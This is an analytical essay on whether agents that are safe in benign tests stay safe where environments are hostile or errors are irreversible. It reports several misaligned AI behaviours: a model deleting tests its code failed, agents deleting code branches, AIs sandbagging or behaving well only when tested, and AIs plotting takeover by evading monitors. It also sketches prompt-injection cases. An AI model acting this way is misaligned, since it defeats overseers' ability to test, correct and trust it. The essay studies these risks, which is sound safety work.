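# Does Safe Behaviour in Benign Environments Carry Over to Hostile and Irreversible Ones?

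## What it means for an agent to be safe in benign, hostile and irreversible environments

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. A coding agent, for instance, reads files, runs commands, and edits or deletes what it finds. Developers usually test agents where mistakes do little harm and nobody is working against them, then deploy them where one or both of those conditions don't hold. Whether good behaviour in testing predicts good behaviour in deployment is an open question in AI safety, and the answer depends a good deal on what "safe" meant in testing.

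Suppose a company wants an agent to tidy up old files. Engineers first test it in a disposable folder of copied files, with a saved snapshot they can restore. Over several hundred runs, the agent removes duplicates, archives stale logs and leaves everything else alone. The company then gives the same agent the same job on its live system. Some of the customer records have no backup, so a wrong deletion may be permanent. The live system also holds emails, support tickets and uploads from strangers, any of whom may have written something to steer the agent. The programmer Simon Willison treats accidental damage and planted instructions as separate safety problems, and worries more about planted instructions. But accidents also happen without planted instructions. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of misbehaviour that includes agents deleting remote branches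 of code after misreading an instruction.

### Policies, rewards, costs and shifts

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard picture, along with a set of small grid puzzles that test for unsafe behaviour. The environment is everything the agent acts on. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number whose total the agent should maximise. A policy is the rule, learned or written, that the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. For a coding agent built on a language model, the policy is in effect what the model would do next, given its instructions, its tools and the text in its input.

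Reward on its own can miss safety entirely, since an agent may earn full marks for a tidy folder while deleting something valuable. One common remedy is a second number, the cost, which measures harm, together with a limit on it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the usual form of this safety constraint:

$$J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost under the policy $\pi$, and $d$ is the limit. Because the cost is an expected value, the constraint limits only the average harm across runs. If the limit is one unit of harm per run, a policy that does one unit every time satisfies it, and so does a policy that does no harm in 999 of every 1,000 runs and 1,000 units in the remaining one.

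Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training or testing and those it meets later. In one of the grid puzzles, the agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and in the test version the bridge is one cell away from where it was. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) had already listed distribution shift as a research problem, along with how to let an agent explore without irrecoverable consequences. A shift can also come from how people behave. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of evaluators who put less effort into getting round a model's safeguards than its users collectively do. It distinguishes this from "black swans", inputs too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to turn up in deployment. Black swans can appear without any shift, because deployment involves more draws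 from the same mix of situations.

### Why random noise is not hostility

In a benign environment, no adversary is trying to make the agent fail. The environment can still be difficult, because networks time out, users phrase things badly and sensors drift. In a hostile environment, an adversary chooses some of the inputs or events to make the agent fail.

Another of the puzzles by Leike and colleagues shows how a hostile environment differs from one governed by chance. The agent enters a room with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In the white room, the reward is placed at random. In the red room, a foe predicts the agent's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to open. The two rooms look equally uncertain to a newcomer, but they call for different policies. In the white room, the agent can learn which box holds the reward more often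 and stick with it, whereas in the red room it has to randomise because the foe exploits any predictable choice.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, quantified this gap for image classifiers by comparing the smallest deliberately chosen change that flips a classifier's answer with the amount of random noise needed to do the same. If the input has $d$ values and the boundary between the classes is fairly flat, the noise must be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large. For a 100-by-100 greyscale picture, $d$ is 10,000 and the factor is about 100. An attacker who can search only a randomly chosen one per cent of the possible directions needs a change about ten times the minimum. The same factor should not be expected for an agent reading email, because text is not a picture and the result depends on the boundary being fairly flat. But the result does show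 how a system can withstand a lot of random noise and still fail under a much smaller change that an attacker could look for.

The same caution applies to robustness tests of agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 language models as agents on two benchmarks and injected tool failures with a probability of 20%. Most of the models handled the failures well. The study did not test adversarial attacks, and its fault scores are not evidence about them, because the injected failures were random, while an attacker can choose when to make a tool fail.

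Text alone is often enough to make an environment hostile for a language-model agent. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent reads, in order to redirect it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it. Database software had a similar weakness, which engineers could fix by making the software keep commands and data apart. A language model receives everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so there is no such boundary to enforce, and David C thinks there may never be a complete fix. By that reasoning, any environment where an agent reads text from strangers is potentially hostile, even if nobody has attacked it yet.

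### What it takes to undo a mistake

An irreversible error is a mistake whose harm no later action can undo. In the grid puzzles, an agent makes one by pushing a box into a corner, because it can never pull the box out again. For real computer systems, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring things exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or system responsible must already have the authority to write that state back, and outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. The disposable test folder meets all three. An email delivered to the wrong person fails the last one, even if a backup exists.

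Their experiments also show that restoring an earlier state is not always the same as undoing an action. Putting back a saved copy of a file returned the original bytes but erased whatever a colleague had legitimately added since the agent's edit. In Git, a tool programmers use to track versions of their code, the documented way of reversing a commit did not bring everything back if a merge was pending. These findings are in tension with *Revisable by Design* (2026), which sorts an agent's actions into those that leave the world unchanged, those with an exact inverse and those with no practical remedy, and assumes that a task's tools fix the mix of these before work begins. Waghmare and Sufi's results suggest that the same action can be reversible at one time and irreversible at another, depending on who has changed the system in between. *Revisable by Design* still seems right that an agent's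 own record of events can always be rolled back by cutting text from its context, whereas the outside world can be rolled back only in part.

Judgements about reversibility also vary. In a draft catalogue of 536 agent tools, Waghmare and Sufi put 115 in the least recoverable of five classes. A reviewer (one of the two authors, with AI assistance) then rated 148 of the tools, agreeing with the catalogue on 75 and placing 67 in a less recoverable class and six in a more recoverable one. Much of the disagreement was about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

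### The two changes together

An environment can be hostile, irreversible, both or neither, and the file-tidying agent could face any of these four cases.

| | Benign: nothing chooses events to make the agent fail | Hostile: an adversary chooses some inputs or events |
|---|---|---|
| **Later action can undo errors** | The agent deletes the wrong file in the test folder, and an engineer restores the snapshot. | Security testers plant instructions in a file in the test folder. The agent follows them, and an engineer restores the snapshot. |
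| **Nothing can undo errors** | The agent misreads a request on the live system and deletes the only copy of last year's invoices. | A stranger's support ticket contains planted instructions. The agent follows them and emails customer records to the stranger. |

Hostility changes what the agent observes, so it is a distribution shift unless the tests already included attacks of the same quality. Irreversibility, however, may not affect the agent's observations. The live folder can look the same as the test folder, and the agent can issue the same commands with the same error rate, but without the snapshot, mistakes that were harmless in testing become permanent. A method that watches for unfamiliar inputs would not detect this change.

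Testers can easily run the tests in the top row of the table, but they mostly have to simulate those in the bottom row because running them for real would cause damage.

### One failure rate, four outcomes

Suppose the agent fails at random on 0.1% of its tasks. In the benign environment with a snapshot, this hardly matters, because somebody just repeats about one task in a thousand.

Now suppose that any failure is final, a catastrophe in the sense of an irreversible error grave enough to ruin the whole attempt. If each task fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ tasks is

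$$S(n) = (1-p)^n, \qquad S(1000) = 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

The agent has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 tasks, an even chance of surviving 693, and a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. To have a 99% chance of surviving all 1,000, it would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000. So a flaw that was negligible becomes more likely than not to ruin the project, even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

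In a hostile environment, it matters what "at random" means. The failures might belong to particular inputs, so that 99.9% of inputs are fine every time and 0.1% go wrong every time. An adversary who finds one of the bad inputs can then present it repeatedly, and the failure rate on what the adversary presents approaches 100%. Finding one by blind trial takes about a thousand attempts, fewer if the adversary knows something about the agent. Alternatively, every input might have the same 0.1% chance of failure each time it is presented. Choosing inputs then gains the adversary nothing, although persistence still helps, since a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one failure. How much worse a hostile environment is than a benign one therefore depends on how much failures cluster on particular inputs.

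There is some evidence that failures cluster quite a bit by task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of repeated runs collected by METR, a group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed; if failures were independent, the figure would have been about 60%. These were failures to finish a task, not harmful acts, so they are only suggestive here. Even with clustering, the 37% figure holds as long as each of the thousand tasks is a fresh draw from the same mix. But a company that uses the agent repeatedly on one kind of task will probably never see a failure, though if it is unlucky, every run will fail.

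The formula also depends on risk staying constant over a run. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a similar model for a single task, with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Ord later concluded that this chance probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the usual success curves cannot settle whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, produces the same falling curve. In Zhao's experiments with two open models on an artificial step-by-step task, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. If that holds more widely, long runs are riskier than a calculation from short ones would suggest.

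An adversary can do damage by controlling only a small part of the run. If it writes one task in a thousand and makes the agent fail that task every time, the average failure rate roughly doubles, to 0.2%, which would still look excellent on a benchmark. If failures are final, survival over a thousand tasks drops from 37% to about 14%. If the company can undo them, the agent just keeps failing the planted task for as long as the adversary resends it.

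Describing an agent's safety across these environments takes three numbers, because a single failure rate omits or blurs some of the information. The average failure rate is the share of ordinary tasks that go wrong. The worst-case failure rate is how often the agent fails on the inputs an adversary would pick. Survival over a run is the chance of reaching the end with no irreversible error. Most benchmarks report something like the average, and a low average failure rate only weakly limits how bad the other two can be.

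Severity complicates what it means for an agent to be safe. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the harm from agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues score safety as one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. An agent that commits low-severity violations on 4% of tasks and an agent that commits high-severity ones on 1% therefore both score 0.99. Treating them as equal may be reasonable when somebody can repair the damage, but the second agent is far worse when nobody can. The study also reports frequency and severity separately, and it excludes safety from its overall reliability average because averaging would hide rare disasters.

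### Three reasons an agent may look safe

An agent can have a clean record in the test folder for quite different reasons. It may have lacked the ability or the opportunity to do harm, perhaps because its permissions did not let it delete anything important. The environment may have undone its mistakes. For example, if the agent deleted the wrong file a dozen times and the folder was restored from a snapshot each time, the final check would find everything in place. Or the agent's own policy may avoid harm, for example by checking whether anything still uses a file before deleting it, and by asking when it cannot tell.

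Clymer and colleagues draw a similar distinction between grounds for calling a system safe. An "inability" argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, a "control" argument is that it could not do so given the restrictions around it, and a "trustworthiness" argument is that it would behave well even though it could do serious damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes much the same division among the conditions an AI system needs to escape human control: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. If any of these is missing, the record will show no escape, whichever one it is.

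The move to the live system affects these reasons differently. The snapshot stays in the test folder, so any safety that came from it is lost. Lack of opportunity ends when the company grants the permissions the job requires. Real inability is a property of the agent and would carry over, and Clymer and colleagues intend their inability arguments to hold across settings. It doesn't help much here, though, because an agent able to tidy a live system is also able to wreck it, and an agent unable to do either can't do the job. That leaves the policy as the only property of the agent that could carry safety over to the live system. But a habit of checking before deleting is worth less if a stranger's text can make the agent abandon it, or if the agent learned to check only the kinds of file it met in the test folder.

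Several kinds of evidence bear on whether safe behaviour in benign environments carries over to hostile and irreversible ones, and none is sufficient alone. Some of it is argument from principle about what a harmless test could reveal. Mathematicians have also proved guarantees for learning agents, under assumptions that a live company system may or may not meet. Researchers can attack and crash simulated robots and game-playing agents as often as they like, but only in a much simpler world. Paired tests give a language-model agent the same task with and without an attacker, nearly always in a sandbox. Records of damage in deployment cover real permanent mistakes, which the other kinds of evidence can only imitate, but they seldom show how many similar tasks went well.

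## The argument that safe tests cannot settle dangerous behaviour

One argument against relying on safe tests needs no experiments at all. Its premises are these:

1. Some situations are too dangerous to test in, because an agent that misbehaved there would do the very damage the testers want to prevent.
2. Developers must therefore infer how the agent would behave there from how it behaves in safe situations.
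3. The two kinds of situation differ in ways that affect the agent's behaviour.
4. If the inference is wrong, nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.

The company with the file-tidying agent faces a mild version of this problem. It can't risk the only copy of its customer records to find out whether the agent would destroy it, so it tests the agent on copies and infers how it would treat the original. Most of the literature is about a far more extreme version, in which the agent is capable enough to take control of the world from humanity and nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

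The premises support the conclusion that safe tests alone can't settle how an agent will behave when the danger is real, so predicting that behaviour from the tests requires an inference. They don't establish some writers' much stronger claim that this inference will probably fail. People make inferences of this kind all the time and are usually right.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known statement of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that AI far more capable than people will kill everyone. Point 3 in Section A is that developers must get alignment right (make the system's goals safe for people) on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Yudkowsky allows that developers can learn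 a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but not from an error that kills them. He thinks that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work, and that most of the danger comes from not having those retries.

Point 10, in Section B.1, applies this to training. Developers normally train a system by running it, scoring its outputs and adjusting it, but they can't do that with outputs that kill the person scoring them. So they have to train at a level of capability where even a badly aligned system poses no threat, and the resulting good behaviour has to carry over, across a large distribution shift, to a level where such a system would be dangerous.

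Yudkowsky expects the shift to be large because a more intelligent system has more options, and some problems may not appear until it has them. One such problem is a system deliberately appearing more aligned than it is. He guesses, for lack of better information, that this problem appears about as early as the average one, in which case around half of the problems will first appear after it. Researchers could try to produce the late problems early in a laboratory, but this would work only if they foresaw the problems, managed to produce them, and found solutions that still held for the real ones. A system's chance to overpower its makers is especially hard to reproduce, because the system seriously considers that option only once it expects to win. Yudkowsky expects training against an imitation of that moment to produce local patches that later fail.

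The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the sixth essay of a series on solving the alignment problem, calls the difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". A dangerous input is a context in which going rogue is a genuine option for the AI and could succeed. Safe inputs are those that developers can use for training and testing without that risk. The AI needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, which is much easier than behaving well on all of them. But one success isn't enough, because more capable systems and new contexts require further leaps from safe to dangerous inputs. Carlsmith still counts an early success as evidence about the method, and a powerful AI that turned out safe could help with the next leap.

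Carlsmith thinks this might not be so hard on its own. He lists five things that make it harder with advanced AI:

- Developers may be unable to judge the AI's behaviour even on safe inputs, because its actions are too complicated to follow or because they can't tell whether it is honest. They may then reward lies they fail to catch.
- They may recognise good behaviour without being able to produce it. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, are a current example: the model is capable of refusing, developers can see when it doesn't, no catastrophe is at stake, and they still can't reliably prevent it.
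- Some safe inputs are out of reach. Developers can't yet observe how an AI would behave in a world where someone really had cured cancer, and they can't train on many tasks that each take months. As systems become more capable, more inputs become dangerous and fewer safe ones remain.
- The AI may actively work against its developers' safety efforts, for instance by underperforming on purpose.
- Developers can't see how the AI reaches its decisions, which makes its behaviour on new inputs harder to predict.

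Most of these problems reduce the evidence from safe inputs or make it noisier. An AI that works against its tests is worse, because it produces the reassuring results itself. Carlsmith also cautions against inferring too much from a flaw in training. An AI that learned to cheat on its tasks in ways its developers missed might go on cheating, but that wouldn't mean it would try to take over the world when it got the chance.

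### When retraining is enough

The argument depends on some errors being too large to learn from. In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers what would remain of the alignment problem without such errors. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the average over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In such a situation, an AI cannot quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people, because retraining would change its behaviour before it did anything irreversibly bad.

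Under those conditions, distribution shift mostly stops being a safety problem. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but developers keep training it on the decisions that actually come up, and it adapts. They don't have to anticipate the tricky cases. Christiano's formal goal is that over $T$ decisions, the system's total shortfall against an aligned system should be at most

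$$O\left(\rho k \sqrt{T}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the most that any one decision can cost, assuming aligned behaviour from then on, and $k$ is the number of decisions that pass before the data from one of them can affect the model. Dividing by $T$ gives an average shortfall of about $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$ per decision, which shrinks the longer the system runs.

Suppose that a decision by the file-tidying agent can cost at most £1, and that it makes 1,000 decisions between retrainings. Ignoring the constant hidden by the $O$, the bound over 100 million decisions is £10 million, or 10p per decision. Over 10 billion decisions, the bound per decision falls to 1p. Now suppose one decision can cost the company everything it has, say £50 million. The bound is then at least £50 million however long the agent runs, so it doesn't rule out any loss the company could suffer.

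Even in the favourable case, the guarantee rests partly on informal argument. The standard training method has a bound of this kind for convex problems, which have a single valley for the method to descend into. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect a similar bound there.

Christiano splits alignment roughly into low stakes and "handling catastrophes", and says he can define the first but doesn't quite know how to formulate the second. The personal research notes *low vs high stakes alignment* call the second part "high stakes". In high-stakes alignment, developers need the system to be reliable on rare inputs before it meets them. Redwood Research attempted this on a small scale by training a classifier to let almost no violent text through.

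Low stakes and reversibility aren't quite the same. An agent can't take back a slightly rude email, but the stakes are low if such emails do little harm. A hostile environment can also be low-stakes. If an attacker finds a trick that works until the next retraining, the damage is at most about $\rho k$, provided that retraining removes the weakness. Low-stakes environments can still be unsafe. Christiano describes a world in which nothing big can change quickly, but things still go badly wrong through thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

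### How much having one try proves

People often have to be right the first time. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith calls an action a "critical try" with respect to an assumption if the action relies on that assumption and would fail critically if it were false. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to the assumption that it contains no deadly poison, because someone who was wrong would not survive to learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because the assumption is almost certainly true. In his essay on safe and dangerous inputs, Carlsmith similarly says he trusts his best friend Bob not to kill him, although Bob has never had the chance.

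These cases are easy because we have a lot of evidence about bottled water and best friends. Carlsmith's harder example is the moon landing, a complicated technical project that worked on the first safety-critical try. He thinks people manage this by first learning what they need in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one. *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?*, a short forum post, starts from a less encouraging comparison with software, which almost never works on its first test. I don't think we can learn much about AI from either track record.

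The moon landing shows, though, that a project can succeed even if it has only one real attempt and relies on inference from safer settings. So the argument depends mostly on the premise that safe and dangerous situations differ in ways that matter.

The other premises are also open to question. People may be able to avoid some of the situations that are too dangerous to test in. Carlsmith ties the first critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning an AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. He thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from ever having this advantage, by keeping everyone else strong enough to resist. Preventing a group of AIs from having it jointly is harder, because defending against a superintelligent hacker may require another superintelligent AI, which might join the attacker. AIs could also disempower people without coordinating, if enough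 of them sought power at around the same time. The more spread out those attempts are, the more time people have to notice and correct each one.

By definition, nobody can correct a failure that kills everyone, but developers still learn from other failures, including any takeover attempt they catch. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky often moves from "you have to get alignment right on the first critical try" to the claim that earlier experiments and failures teach nothing. Christiano accepts only the first claim. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* concedes that weaker systems yield useful information, so the disagreement is about how much of it will still apply to stronger ones.

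### Yudkowsky and Shlegeris on what changes

That disagreement intensified in August 2025, when MIRI's *The problem* (2025) appeared on the forum LessWrong. It introduces AI as an extinction threat and reports that MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response. It also repeats the claim that many problems will need solving on the first critical try. In the comments, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research objected that this claim depends on AI becoming powerful suddenly. He argued that if roughly human-level systems exist for a few years first, developers can study them and use them for safety work.

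Yudkowsky answered with a story about a city raising a dragon that will grow strong enough to burn the city down. The dragon may take a day or a decade to grow up, and there may be a hundred dragons instead of one. In every case, what the keepers learned from harmless young dragons has to hold the first time grown dragons could defeat the army.

Shlegeris agreed that no plan avoids all risk, but said Yudkowsky was making the much stronger claim that the generalisation probably fails. He pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He also separated two levels of capability that the dragon story does not distinguish: the level at which AIs start plotting against their developers and the level at which they could win. If plotting starts much earlier, developers can try out remedies while the plots still fail. If it starts much later, they have highly capable AIs that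 aren't plotting and can help. Shlegeris didn't think these arguments were very robust. A third commenter noted a drawback of a wide gap, since lessons from the weak plotters must then carry over to far more capable ones.

Yudkowsky then gave a rough numerical example in which two dozen things change between the regime where failures are survivable and the one where they are fatal. Developers notice early signs of twelve changes, and they foresee another six and produce them on purpose. The last six take them by surprise, a third of the developers' solutions fail, and everyone dies. His examples of such changes included AIs becoming smarter than any individual human and then smarter than humanity as a whole, AIs writing their successors, and AIs gaining options they never had in training.

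Shlegeris didn't see why so many things would change, since machine learning doesn't normally have lots of massive discontinuities. His main objection was that it proves little to say safety mechanisms must work where some condition X is true but can be tested only where X is false, unless someone also explains what X changes. When X is "the AIs can take over", he agreed that it would be foolish to assume that AIs which behaved well without power will behave well with it. But he thought the danger came mainly from AIs that act adversarially, because such an AI may reveal the problem only when it can succeed. If the AIs aren't acting adversarially, there is much less reason to expect trouble at that point. He therefore proposed ruling out adversarial behaviour beforehand, which would make the move to untested conditions less frightening.

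The third commenter, restating Yudkowsky's point in terms he could endorse, compared testing an AI with testing cars and satellites. Crash tests are good evidence because the cars on the road are nearly exact copies of the ones tested. Satellites are harder to test, since a vacuum chamber doesn't remove gravity and some parts fail only after years. An AI that can tell whether it has a genuine chance to take over is like a satellite that runs substantially different code after launch, which engineers cannot test beforehand. Sufficiently realistic fake opportunities to take over would solve this, but the commenter doubted that anyone could build them. How well current models recognise tests is an empirical question.

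The adversary in this argument is the agent itself, not a stranger planting instructions in its input. If the file-tidying agent can't distinguish the live folder from the copy, or behaves the same way in both, its error rate in testing is good evidence of its error rate on the live system, although each error does more harm there. But if it behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, several hundred clean runs are almost no evidence that it will behave well on the live system. Engineers can, by contrast, safely test how the agent responds to planted instructions in the disposable copy, though perhaps less persistently than real attackers would.

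Several reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, thought its argument needed a sudden jump in capability. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects their objections ("FOOM" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast). The philosopher William MacAskill expects people to align a system slightly below human level, use it to help align the next, and so on. A commenter replied that no jump is necessary, because successive models might scheme undetected for years, and the first one able to win would be the first real test of every method used on its predecessors. This is a fair answer to MacAskill, but it assumes hidden scheming, so it also depends on Shlegeris's condition.

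Yudkowsky also argued that developers' methods were already failing, since one of Anthropic's Sonnet models was deleting tests that its code didn't pass. He asked how many such failures it would take before people expected another. Shlegeris replied that if developers worked on this kind of cheating until their remedies held up, and then scaled slowly, the remedies would probably last through another tenfold increase in effective computing power. A comment on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue written in response to this dispute, more usefully suggests that a team that keeps fixing problems after they appear is less likely to prevent the next one. A team that has prevented every low-stakes problem in advance would deserve somewhat more trust with a high-stakes one.

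### All of the safeguards, or any one of them

In Yudkowsky's example, two-thirds of the solutions survive, but everyone still dies. Another commenter in the thread found this odd, because a well-designed system should have redundant safeguards. If several monitors watch an AI for signs of malice and any one of them can trigger a shutdown, the AI has to evade all of them.

The arithmetic is easy to do for six safeguards (Yudkowsky doesn't say how many solutions he has in mind). If each survives the change with probability 2/3, independently of the others, the chances that all six survive and that at least one does are

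$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^6 \approx 0.09 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^6 \approx 0.999.$$

So the same safeguards give a 9% chance of survival if all of them are needed and a 99.9% chance if any one is enough. Both figures assume that the safeguards fail independently. The table also shows the results if there is a one-in-ten chance that a common cause disables all six, and if all six always survive or fail together. Each safeguard survives with probability 2/3 in every row.

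| How the safeguards fail | All six needed | Any four needed | Any one enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 9% | 68% | 99.9% |
| One-in-ten chance of a common cause, otherwise independently | 15% | 73% | 90% |
| Always together | 67% | 67% | 67% |

When any one safeguard is enough to prevent disaster, the common cause raises the chance of disaster from about 0.1% to 10%. Adding more safeguards of the same kind barely helps, because the common cause would disable them too. When all six are needed, shared failures lower the chance of disaster.

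Real systems mix the two arrangements. A backup protects the company's invoices from deletion but doesn't stop the agent from emailing customer records to a stranger. If the company faces three kinds of harm and has two safeguards against each, at least one safeguard in each pair must survive. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance of that is $(8/9)^3$, or about 70%. Yudkowsky's pessimism makes most sense if the two dozen changes create many separate problems, each with its own solution, while the commenter's optimism makes most sense if the solutions all guard against the same problem.

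*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* disputes the pessimistic multiplication. If 24 things must all go right and each does so independently with probability 0.95, the chance of success is only 29%. To reach 90%, each would need a probability of about 0.996, which sounds overconfident. The dialogue's more optimistic character replies that almost anything looks unlikely if you divide it into enough steps. Image generators work, though someone could have argued that they never would because they had to get hands, birds, composition and colour right. Those problems weren't independent. A comment on the dialogue adds that the multiplication is valid if each probability takes the earlier successes into account. People go wrong when they forget this or treat optional steps as required. The same caution applies to the 99.9%, which also comes from assuming independence.

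*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail, to see how likely they are to fail together. This matters because ten layers of safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, but once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training methods: training a model on human ratings, on another AI's ratings, or on the judgements of a supervisor weaker than the model. Dung and Mai find that these three share almost all their failure conditions, including deception that emerges early in training and tasks that are as hard to judge as to do.

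One of the seven conditions is that a system generalises from its alignment training in dangerous ways, for instance by behaving well in situations like those in training and badly elsewhere. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to it. The exception is a proposed system that would explain and predict without acting, which Dung and Mai expect to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. This is a problem for the redundancy reply, because the safeguards are meant to withstand bad generalisation from safe to dangerous situations, yet on this analysis it is also the most likely cause of their failing together.

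The study is exploratory and rests on argument, not experiments. Its table and text are inconsistent on whether one technique, iterated amplification, is prone to deception and collusion. It also covers only methods for making the AI itself safer, leaving out monitoring and safety evaluations, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they work so differently. An agent that can recognise and exploit weak points may still cause correlated failures by waiting to act until several safeguards are down at once. But a backup on a disk that the file-tidying agent can't reach doesn't depend on how the agent generalises, so it probably protects the invoices better than another round of similar training would.

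## What can be proved about learning when some mistakes are permanent

A backup protects the company's invoices whatever the agent has learned. Without a backup, the agent has to know which actions are dangerous, and it can't safely find out by trying them. Learning theorists have proved that an agent can't solve this problem from experience alone, but can with some kinds of outside help.

### Two environments that look the same until it is too late

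*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two states and two actions. The agent starts in a good state. Action a earns a reward of 1 and leaves it there, while action b moves it to a bad state, where it earns nothing forever, whatever it does. The bad state is a trap, meaning that the agent can no longer achieve good long-run results from it. A second environment is the same but with the two actions swapped, so a leads to the trap and b is safe.

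The agent cannot tell which environment it is in before its first action, so it starts with b with the same probability $q$ in both. It then falls into the trap with probability $q$ in the original environment and $1-q$ in the mirror image. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the environments the agent has at least an even chance of ruin on its first move. The agent learns all it needs from that move, but if it guessed wrong, it is already in the trap.

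Theorists measure such failures by regret, which is how much worse an agent does than a reference policy over a period. They usually want regret to be sublinear, growing more slowly than the number of steps $T$, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Christiano's $\sqrt{T}$ bound meets this standard. In Kosoy's example, regret in one of the two environments is at least about $T/2$, so the average loss does not shrink towards zero.

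Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the same difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it. In practice, an agent can often leave things alone, but that only helps if someone already knows that doing so is safe, and the agent in the example doesn't know this.

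### How the usual guarantees avoid the problem

Many learning algorithms do have proofs of sublinear regret. Most of those proofs assume that any error can be made up for later, and the assumption takes several forms:

- The environment resets after each episode, as the test folder does when an engineer restores the snapshot.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps.
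- Regret counts only what the agent could still achieve from its present state. An agent in Hell then scores perfectly, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.
- A single decision can cost only a limited amount. Christiano's low-stakes bound relies on a limit of this kind.

If one of these assumptions holds, trying everything is a sensible way to learn. Kosoy notes that algorithms with sublinear regret over sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. An algorithm with an excellent guarantee in the test folder loses that guarantee on the live system, and its exploration could make it a particularly bad one to run on the only copy of the customer records.

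Other researchers give the agent knowledge in advance, such as the exact safety constraint or a policy known to be safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes work in which the agent has a safe fallback that satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The agent uses up that room on risky exploration. This is reasonable if each violation does limited harm, which these papers generally assume, but not if one violation can be ruinous.

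### Why a falling average risk is not enough

Sublinear regret is also too weak a goal when mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent's chance of a fatal mistake at step $t$ is $1/t$, starting from step 2. The risk falls towards zero, and so does its average over the run. But the chance of surviving to step $T$ is

$$\prod_{t=2}^{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right)=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdots\frac{T-1}{T}=\frac{1}{T}.$$

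After 1,000 steps, the average risk per step has been only about 0.65%, and the agent has a 0.1% chance of still being in business. If the risk falls as $1/t^2$ instead, the result is very different:

$$\prod_{t=2}^{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{t^2}\right)=\frac{T+1}{2T}\longrightarrow\frac{1}{2}.$$

This agent has a 50% chance of surviving forever. Its risks add up to about 0.64 over an endless run, whereas the sum of $1/t$ grows without bound. An agent can have a nonzero chance of surviving forever only if its risks have a finite sum, and near-certain survival requires that sum to be close to zero.

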